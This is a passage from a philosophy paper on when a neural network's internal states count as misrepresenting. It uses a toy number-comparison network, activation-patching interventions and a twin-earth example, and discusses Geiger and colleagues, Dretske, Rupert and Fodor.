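Someone could reply that the state represents "differing by no more than 0.1", which is true of 0.50 and 0.55. On this description, no internal state is wrong, and the network is correctly performing a slightly different task. The same kind of reinterpretation changed "cow" to "cow or horse" in the farm example. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, an imperfect network implements the algorithm that includes its exceptions. They suggest two reasons why the simpler algorithm might still explain more.

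The first is that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. This happens during training, because a yes for 0.50 and 0.55 would increase the error, and further steps would tend to shrink the margin of 0.1. After training, the weights are fixed, so any correction must come from elsewhere, such as a user who complains or a model's own check of its written working. Without such a correction, the standard that makes the answer wrong lies in the past, as in Dretske's theory, or in what the engineers wanted.

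The second reason is that simpler descriptions may predict better. Rupert makes a similar point about the unit that responds to John. If the person once says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, we could describe the unit as representing "John or Tom", but that description fits past cases too closely and will probably do worse on new ones. This point is plausible for an occasional slip but less helpful for a network with fixed weights, which makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input. Also, "differing by no more than 0.1" is hardly more complicated than "the same", and it predicts the network's answers better. So simplicity is a reason to call the state wrong when the exceptions are few and scattered, but not when they follow a rule of their own.

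If we accept that the state is wrong, its error can help to explain the wrong answer. Suppose a researcher corrects the state by replacing h3 and h4 with their values for the pair 0 and 1, which are 0 and 0.9. The output becomes 0.9 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is above zero, so the answer changes to no, which is correct.

The two errors are not linked by definition either, so Fodor's complaint about drilling for water doesn't apply. Given 0.20, 0.25, 0.50, 0.55, the network is wrong about both pairs, but the errors cancel out. Its answer, yes, is still correct because neither pair matches. The activations are enough to explain why the network answers yes in both cases. To explain why yes is wrong in one case and right in the other, we have to compare the activations with the items they are supposed to track.

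No such repair could remove the difference between the twin networks. Suppose a cook on the twalum planet asks each network whether she can put her foil in the oven. Both give her the same answer. If the Earth network's state represents aluminium, that network is mistaking twalum for aluminium, while the other network makes no mistake. Nobody could correct the Earth network's error by changing an activation, because the other network has exactly the same activations and makes no error.
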